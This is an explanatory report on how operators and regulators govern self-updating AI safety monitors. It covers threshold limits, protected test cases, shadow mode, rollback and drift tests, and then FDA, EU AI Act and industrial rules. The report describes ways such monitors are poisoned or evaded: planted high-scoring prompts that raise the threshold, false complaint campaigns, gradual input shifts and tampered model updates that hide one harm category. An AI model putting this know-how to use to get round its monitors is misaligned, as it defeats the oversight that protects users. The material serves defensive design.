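Updates are still hardest to test when conditions change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, designed a policy that learns from recent results how readily to approve updates. The software may also decline to decide a case, for a fixed penalty. As long as conditions change gradually, the average loss can't exceed that penalty plus a small margin. A safety monitor could decline by passing a request to a person or a stronger model. But Feng assumes a new batch of correctly labeled, representative cases in every round, and the operator of a monitor rarely has enough labeled harmful cases.

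### A fixed floor and a limit on movement

Any test can let a bad update through, so an operator also needs limits that still apply when that happens. One such limit is a fixed floor, which is a frozen detector or set of rules whose alarms no update can cancel. The system raises an alarm if either the floor or the adaptive monitor does.

On the imagined service, with the bell-curve scores from the first section, a frozen copy of the monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch 53% of harmful requests and add at most 100 false alarms a day. Even if poisoning made the adaptive monitor useless, the frozen copy would still catch 53% of harmful requests in traffic like that in the original tests. The frozen copy can still fall behind new attacks or stop working properly when the underlying language model changes, so the operator has to test it and occasionally replace it outside the learning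 process.

A frozen component guarantees a minimum level of protection only if nothing can override it. Kim and colleagues keep the base guardrail in LiSA unchanged, but a learned "allow" rule can let through a request that the base guardrail would have refused.

An operator can also limit how far the threshold moves, both in one step and in total. If s is the largest step and M the largest total movement from the original threshold T<sub>0</sub>, every new threshold must satisfy

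$$
|T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{old}}| \le s \quad\text{and}\quad |T_{\text{new}} - T_0| \le M
$$

The step limit gives people time to notice a change but can't stop a slow one. In the earlier example, T rose by 0.02 standard deviations a week and detection fell from 80% to 44% in 50 weeks. With a total limit of 0.25 standard deviations, T would stop rising after about three months, with detection still at 72%. A person would then have to decide whether to move the limit.

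These limits can also delay a necessary correction. After one model update in the experiments by Shire and Kim, the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%. If the scores had simply shifted upward, T would have had to rise by about 1.3 standard deviations to restore the old rate. With a step limit of 0.1 standard deviations a week, that would take 13 weeks, with excessive false alarms until then. The operator should therefore treat a new underlying model as a new release, with new tests and a new T<sub>0</sub>.

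### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

Software could have permission to lower T or add a blocking rule, while only a person could raise T or allow something the monitor used to block. Complaint campaigns and false "not spam" reports then couldn't loosen the monitor by themselves.

The danger is a monitor that only gets stricter. If T fell by 0.02 standard deviations a week for 50 weeks, the service would catch 97 of its 100 daily harmful requests instead of 80, but false alarms would rise from 999 a day to about 9,200. The monitor would also be an easy target for attackers who want to block harmless use. After just one incident, SED, the self-updating defense that Noor and Jiang tested, started blocking most legitimate changes to channel membership.

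Automatic tightening therefore needs its own limits. An operator can cap the total number of extra false alarms from automatic changes and check how much each new rule would block. Each change can also have an expiry date, so that it doesn't stay in place just because nobody reviewed it.

### Test cases that outsiders can't reach

A gate depends on its test cases, and an attacker who can change those can get a bad update approved. With Shire and Kim's threshold reset, this takes only a few planted cases. The reset puts T near the tenth-highest of 1,000 stored scores, so ten harmful prompts with very high scores can take all ten top places and push T up to their level. In one of their tests, as few as five planted prompts reduced detection by ten points.

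Users should therefore not be able to add to this reference set, either directly or through software that copies recent traffic into it. Someone has to refresh the set by hand as ordinary use changes, and an insider can still tamper with it. The reset also doesn't measure how well the monitor detects harmful cases, so the operator needs a stored set of those to test it on.

Shire and Kim tested an attacker who could tamper with the update of the underlying language model. The attacker tried to make the guardrail miss one category of harm while leaving its other behavior normal. The attack succeeded for one of the three targeted categories, in three of five runs. Neither the ranking check nor the check on harmless scores detected the tampering. Testing the guardrail on held-out labeled harmful prompts from all three categories revealed every successful attack.

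These hidden cases protect only the categories they cover, and the gate has to score each category separately. Suppose ten categories have equal numbers of cases and the gate tolerates a five-point drop in average detection. Detection in one category could then fall from 80% to 40% and the update would still pass, because the average would drop by only four points.

The cases also lose value with reuse, as any test set does, so the operator has to keep writing new ones. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* warns that checking every category at the end doesn't help if the team repeats that check until something passes.

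### Trial runs and rollback

Stored cases can't represent everything users do, so an operator can test the new version on live traffic before it replaces the old one. In this trial run, often called shadow mode, both versions score the same requests, but only the old version's decisions take effect.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a procedure for updating the policy of a guardrail around AI agents. A proposed policy must first meet fixed standards for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. It then runs in shadow mode on a sample of traffic, and if that goes well, it makes real decisions for a limited share of traffic. The policy in use is a separate copy, so later edits to the draft don't change it.

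As in an audit, reviewers can concentrate on requests where the two versions disagree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, tested a method based on this idea with many kinds of models. The method needed a median of 327 labels to reach a decision, compared with 2,906 when labeling traffic at random. It approved 56% of the harmless updates without any labels, because the two versions hardly ever disagreed.

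Unlabeled data isn't enough to approve an update to a safety monitor, because even if the update changes only a tiny share of verdicts, those could include every harmful request the monitor catches. Someone has to read a sample of the requests that only the old version flags.

A trial run also can't show how people will react. Users don't complain about a refusal they never received, and attackers don't look for ways around a monitor that isn't blocking them. A limited release can reveal both reactions, and fewer people suffer if the update is bad. Running two versions takes more computing time, and each stage delays a useful update.

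If a problem appears after release, the operator can go back to an earlier version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, recommends deciding beforehand which measurements will trigger an automatic rollback. Rolling back is quick if the operator has kept the old versions, but after poisoning, the previous version may be just as bad.

Suppose false reports start on March 3 and the operator notices on March 20. With nightly updates, 17 versions have learned from them, so going back one night removes almost none of their effect. The operator has to restore the version from March 2 and retrain it on checked feedback. Until that retraining is done, the monitor lacks everything it had properly learned since March 2. Gradual poisoning is harder to undo because the operator may be unable to find the date it began.

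### Who may change what

At Sangfor, language models write new training examples for each threat, but retraining starts only after a person confirms the threat. Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes the loop "hard to poison".

Confirming that attacks are real keeps invented ones out of the training data, but it takes staff time and doesn't show whether the resulting update blocks too much. Reviewers should also see examples of what the monitor would newly block and newly allow.

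Given these strengths and weaknesses, an operator could divide permissions as follows:

| Change | Can software make it alone? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reset T on protected harmless cases | Yes | T stays within its total limit, and detection on hidden harmful cases holds up |
| Lower T or add a narrow blocking rule | Yes, temporarily | A cap on extra false alarms and an expiry date |
| Raise T for another reason, or allow something previously blocked | No | A person reads a sample of the requests that would newly pass |
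| Retrain the scorer | Only the preparation | A person confirms the threat, and the update passes the gate and a trial run |
| Change the floor, the reference set or the hidden cases | No | Someone outside the team that builds the updates approves |

### Checking every day without extra false alarms

After release, the operator wants to know as soon as the monitor gets worse, but checking an ordinary statistical test every day causes extra false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with a test designed to have a 10% false alarm rate. The rate was 10% when they checked the test once, but it soon rose well above that when they checked repeatedly as data arrived.

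Sequential tests avoid this by using estimates that stay valid however often someone looks. Applied to a monitor's miss rate, the rule that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose is to raise an alarm when

$$
L_t > U + \varepsilon
$$

Here U is a cautious upper estimate of the miss rate before release, L<sub>t</sub> is a cautious lower estimate from the first t labeled cases after release, and ε is the increase in the miss rate that the operator will tolerate. If the real increase never exceeds ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

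Suppose the monitor missed 200 of 1,000 harmful test cases before release. The upper estimate U is then about 22.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm sounds once the operator can be confident that the live miss rate is above 27.5%.

Harmless changes don't trigger this rule. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas ran a program for reading handwritten digits on several kinds of distorted images. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently made the program perform worse, although such a shift would hardly bother people.

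When conditions keep changing, the rule tracks the average miss rate since release, which can hide a recent decline in performance. If the monitor misses 20% of the first 1,000 harmful cases after release and 50% of those that follow, the average passes 27.5% only after another 333 harmful cases. Starting a new test at regular intervals helps, but it produces more false alarms over time.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) built a faster test in *WATCH*. It measures how unusual each new labeled case is compared with stored ones and, like the betting test for auditors, accumulates evidence of a change. On medical spending data, it detected a harmful change after about 116 cases on average, while the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537. It was also more than three times as fast on two other datasets.

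*WATCH* also adapts to mild changes in the inputs by giving more weight to stored cases that resemble current ones, and it raises an alarm only when this no longer works. This prevents unnecessary alarms, but an attacker who changes the inputs gradually might go undetected because each change seems mild. The weighting can also fail without warning on prompts, as Leong found with a similar method. For a safety monitor, it would be wise to run a second test without this adaptation.

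Both tests need correct labels for live cases, but the cases a monitor misses rarely get labeled. An operator can run the hidden harmful cases through the live monitor every day to check whether it has become worse at catching known attacks. To find new attacks, people still have to read a sample of the requests the monitor let through.

### A week with a new attack

Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as entries in a museum catalogue. The imagined service starts to receive 200 of these requests a day on top of its usual traffic, and its monitor catches 20 of them.

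| Day | What the operator does | New attacks caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Confirms the attack | 20 |
| Tuesday | Releases a narrow emergency rule | 140 |
| Wednesday | Retrains the monitor | 140 |
| Thursday | Puts the new version through the update gate | 140 |
| Friday and Saturday | Runs it in shadow mode | 140 |
| Sunday | Lets it decide for 10% of traffic | 145 |
| Monday | Lets it decide for all traffic | 190 |

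Cisco handles new attacks in a similar order. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's analysts first write a rule that matches the text pattern of a new attack. They test it on a large collection of prompts to make sure it doesn't block ordinary use, then release it while the slower retraining continues. Software also collects new research papers and security reports every night and ranks them so that analysts can start with the most urgent threats.

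In the example, the emergency rule matches the jailbreak's fixed wording. A rule that matched any museum catalogue entry would catch more attacks but also block museum staff. Before release, the operator runs the emergency rule on 10,000 stored harmless prompts and finds no matches. By the rule of three, the emergency rule should wrongly block at most about 30 requests a day.

The rule expires after 14 days. Swanda and colleagues set time limits of 30, 60 or 90 days on some of the threats they track, and an operator can set time limits on emergency rules too. Shortly before the rule expires, the operator tests the retrained monitor without it. If the monitor still misses many of the attacks, someone has to renew the rule and record why.

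The new version was ready on Thursday morning, so four days of testing had a price. Releasing it at once would have caught about 200 more attacks by Monday. On the other hand, an untested version might have damaged detection elsewhere. Suppose a bad update would miss 20 more of the usual harmful requests a day and nobody would notice for 50 days, which makes 1,000 misses. Waiting is worthwhile if

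$$
p \times b \times t > g \times w
$$

where p is the chance that the update is bad and the tests would catch it, b is the daily number of extra misses from a bad update, t is the number of days before anyone would notice, g is the daily gain from a good update, and w is the number of days spent testing. Here, waiting reduces the expected number of misses if p is above about 20%.

Without the emergency rule, there would have been about 660 misses over the four days, and p would have to be above 66%. The narrow rule therefore makes careful testing of the full update much easier to justify. As attackers change the wording and the rule catches less, each day of testing again leads to more misses.

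This calculation counts all misses equally and leaves out false alarms. A bad update to a monitor that guards payments can do more harm in an hour than a bad update to a search tool's monitor does in a week. If one successful attack could do great damage, the operator might shorten the trial run or temporarily block more than necessary. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends stricter tests where an AI agent's tools can have serious effects and looser ones for assistants that can only read information.

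## Laws and standards for systems that change after approval

Operators can choose their own update gates and decide who may approve a change. In some industries, a regulator or a standard limits that choice, because a product that changes after approval is no longer the one that was examined. US rules for medical devices address this in the most detail. The European Union's AI Act has a few provisions on systems that keep learning, while the standards for industrial alarms and the guidance for aircraft are stricter.

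### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally has to submit the device for review again. Software that retrained every month could need 12 reviews a year. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to authorize changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

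The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for AI software should contain. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025. The FDA still recommends the same three parts for a plan. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers don't need a plan. But once the FDA has authorized one, failing to follow it generally makes the device illegal to sell.

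One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a safety monitor for intensive care units. The software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists the intended changes. The FDA recommends including only a few, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer should state how often it expects to make each change, whether software or a person will make it, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

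The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer fixes the pass mark for each test in advance. In the example, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly while the detection rate stays within a set margin of the original device's rate. Developers must not have access to the test cases. The FDA also asks what would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data, and how the manufacturer will avoid tuning its software to a test set it reuses. If an update fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update.

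The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, which testing one update at a time can miss.

If the retrained monitor passes, the manufacturer can release it without another review. In a variation on the example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. Its false-alarm and detection rates are unchanged, but the manufacturer needs a new review before it can market the device for prediction, because the plan contains no test of that ability. In another example, the plan includes a change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer needs a new review because it judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

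#### Which version the FDA compares with

The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the latest version. This guards against bio-creep and protects improvements made since the original approval.

Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the legal reference for the comparison is again the original version, from before any changes under that plan. A changed version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

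#### Automatic updates and version numbers

A plan can include changes that software makes by itself, even continuously. The FDA sets no maximum size or frequency for these changes, but it notes that automatic updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers define the range within which the software may change. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, agency staff repeated this advice and urged companies that want automatic updates to discuss them with the FDA before applying.

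Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, reports that the final guidance added a section on version control, which mainly covers versions of the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Each plan has a title and a version number, which the FDA includes in its authorization letter. A device can have only one authorized plan at a time, and changing the plan generally requires another review. During that review, the manufacturer summarizes the updates it has made under the old plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to judge them again.

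The FDA expects a device's labeling to describe the version in use. Devices that carry a unique identifier also need a new one for each new version. If every nightly change counted as a new version, such a device would need 365 identifiers a year.

#### How often manufacturers use plans

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. For 72% of those plans, the researchers found all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They could not say why so few manufacturers use the plans.

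*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher rate, with 28 plans among 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). Most devices in both studies had no plan. Those 28 would be nearly two-thirds of the plans that Dabek and colleagues found over three years, so the two studies probably selected devices or counted plans differently.

The company that makes Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has described an update made under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the detection and false-positive requirements set for the original. The company also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. Fibresolve doesn't learn during use, and neither do most authorized AI devices.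 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the FDA's system will work for devices that do.

In 2023, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles that call for predetermined change control plans to be "focused and bounded". Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that an international forum of device regulators has since finalized advice for agencies that want to introduce such plans. All of this applies to a safety monitor only if it is a medical device or part of one, so it covers a patient alarm but not the guardrail on a general chatbot.

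### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or grade exams. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets them. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

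Under an exception for systems that keep learning, a change isn't substantial if the provider fixed it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model for such a description, but points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. A provider might write that the threshold T can move by at most 0.25 standard deviations, or only that software will adjust T to current traffic, which would permit almost any change.

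A regulator usually does not approve the description either. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems, so the company that writes the limits also decides whether they are good enough. Outside assessors help assess some biometric systems and many regulated products, including many medical devices.

Article 15 also addresses failures that adaptive monitors are prone to. It requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its future inputs. Retraining a monitor on its own verdicts creates this kind of feedback. The article also calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but it sets no test for whether the safeguards are sufficient.

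Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly to help identify substantial modifications. The article doesn't list everything an auditor would need to replay a monitor's decision. Providers have to keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short to reveal a slow change. In the earlier example of a threshold that rose for 50 weeks, an auditor with only the last six months of logs could trace the fall in detection from about 64% to 44%, but not the earlier fall from 80% to about 64%. To find the starting point, the auditor would need the technical documentation, which providers keep for ten years.

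Providers don't have to meet these high-risk requirements yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider could argue that a nightly threshold adjustment doesn't end the exemption.

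#### Whether the Act covers guardrails

A chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it runs on a powerful general-purpose model, so Articles 12, 15 and 43(4) don't cover an ordinary chatbot's guardrail. If a company uses the same model to rank job applicants, the resulting system is high-risk, and the guardrail is part of it. A monitor can also be high-risk as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The Act's introduction gives water-pressure monitoring as an example but excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, which probably rules out most network intrusion detectors.

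Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the 2026 amendments did not postpone. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A guardrail can help reduce those risks, but Article 55 doesn't require anyone to approve its threshold or log each change. Because these duties fall on the model's provider, they generally don't cover a guardrail that another company adds to its own chatbot.

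The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expanded its enforcement role. Providers that signed a voluntary code of practice send the Office a safety report on each such model. They promise to update the report if they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. One small threshold change is unlikely to give them such a reason, but a year of changes in the same direction might.

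### Alarm settings in industrial plants

Two closely related standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, cover the alarms that control-room operators see in refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Both define an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. For each alarm, engineers record what could go wrong, what the operator should do and how much time the operator has to do it. They then choose a setting that gives enough warning.

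Later changes to a setting go through a formal process called management of change. Someone has to justify the change, qualified staff review and approve it, and the site updates its records and informs the operators. The plant's own staff decide, although safety regulators may treat the standards as good practice.

The standards allow some flexibility. An operator can silence a nuisance alarm for a limited time, after which it comes back. Software can switch between settings for plant startup and normal operation if engineers have designed and documented both. A rule that calculated new settings from recent data would need a similar justification.

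The standards also set a rough target of one alarm every ten minutes for each operator, or 144 a day. At that rate, the imagined service's 1,079 daily alarms would keep seven or eight operator positions busy around the clock. When a plant has too many alarms, engineers find the ones that go off most often and correct each one. An alarm budget would instead raise T for all traffic.

These standards would probably apply to an AI detector in a water plant if its warnings reached the control room as alarms, but they don't apply to chatbot guardrails.

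### Learning during flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the most restrictive approach. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service. A manufacturer therefore can't use this guidance to show that a system that learns during operation is safe.

A manufacturer can still collect data from flights, retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. Under EU aviation rules, EASA generally approves major design changes, and authorized companies can approve minor ones. The concept paper also calls for checks during operation that a model's inputs stay within the range for which its performance is guaranteed. These checks let the operator notice some kinds of drift while the model stays frozen.

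| Regime | Who decides on a change | What happens to a threshold that software moves | Monitors it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The FDA in advance, then the manufacturer within the plan | It can move within authorized limits | Those in medical devices, such as patient alarms |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider, sometimes with an outside assessor | It can move as the provider described in advance | Guardrails inside high-risk systems and some infrastructure monitors |
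| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The provider, supervised by the AI Office | No specific rule | Guardrails the provider uses to reduce systemic risk |
| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | The plant's staff | It can move if engineers have justified the rule | Alarms for plant operators |
| EASA concept paper | EASA, or an authorized company for minor changes | The guidance leaves out learning in service | Those in aviation systems |

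### Three ways to regulate a nightly threshold reset

A regulator could forbid systems from learning during use, authorize a plan that limits how they may change, or require logs and review them later. To compare these approaches, suppose the chatbot service with 100,000 requests a day resets its guardrail's threshold, T, every night. Software rescores 6,400 stored harmless prompts and sets T so that 1% of them score above it.

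#### Forbidding changes in use

Under the strictest approach, the operator would turn off the nightly reset and seek approval for each new T. This would add little work, because the reset changes T only after the scorer, the language model or the stored prompts change, and the operator would need approval for that change anyway.

The ban has to cover updates to the language model too. On this service, an update like the worst one Shire and Kim tested would cause about 14,100 extra false alarms a day. If approval of a new threshold took 30 days, users would face more than 420,000 of them. If the operator had to submit the model and the threshold together, it could find the problem before release.

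The ban would stop all adaptation by a rule that uses live traffic or complaints as input. This would protect the guardrail from complaint campaigns, but it would also block emergency rules against new jailbreaks unless the regulator made an exception for them.

#### Authorizing a bounded plan

Under a system like the FDA's, the operator would get approval for the reset procedure instead of each new value. The plan might look like this:

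| Part of the plan | What the operator commits to |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Software resets T once a night for all users, with a fixed formula and a protected set of prompts. T stays within 0.25 standard deviations of its approved value. |
| Modification protocol | Software first tests the new T on separate harmless prompts and hidden harmful ones. Detection has to stay within two percentage points of both the approved version and the previous night's. If it doesn't, the old T stays in force and a person investigates. |
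| Impact assessment | The operator considers planted prompts, differences between the stored prompts and real traffic, and how the reset interacts with emergency rules. |

The plan needs both the detection test and the outer limit on T. With the bell-curve scores from the first section, raising T by 0.07 standard deviations would lower detection by two points, so the detection test would stop a harmful rise long before T reached its outer limit. If a small change to the language model raised every score, T could safely move further because detection would stay the same. If T then reached the outer limit, the operator would know that the system had changed too much for an automatic correction.

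Retraining the scorer or taking reference prompts from live traffic would need new approval, which would seriously restrict an operator that wants to respond to new attacks within a day. This approach also needs a regulator with the authority and expertise to approve the plan, but none of the regimes described here gives anyone that role for ordinary chatbots.

#### Requiring logs and later review

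The most permissive approach lets the operator use any reset rule, provided it records each threshold, the data behind it and the version of the scorer. A regulator then examines the records, perhaps every three months. Updates, including mistaken ones, can therefore take effect before anyone reviews them. If a bad reset cut detection from 80% to 40% just after a review, the service would miss 40 more harmful requests a day, or about 3,600 before the next review.

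Logs of live traffic would not show those misses, so the regulator would also have to require regular tests on known harmful cases, with the results sent to someone who can order the operator to restore the old threshold.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA may accept more uncertainty before approving medical devices that use generative AI, in return for more monitoring afterwards. The idea comes from an August 2026 discussion paper. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper asks for comments and isn't guidance.

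The discussion paper also raises the question of how to evaluate a machine that supervises another AI system. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't said what evidence it needs when a language model selects an update, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of the change. The same gap would affect the chatbot service if a language model labeled the hidden cases used to decide whether T may move. A regulator would then have to check that model as well as the guardrail.
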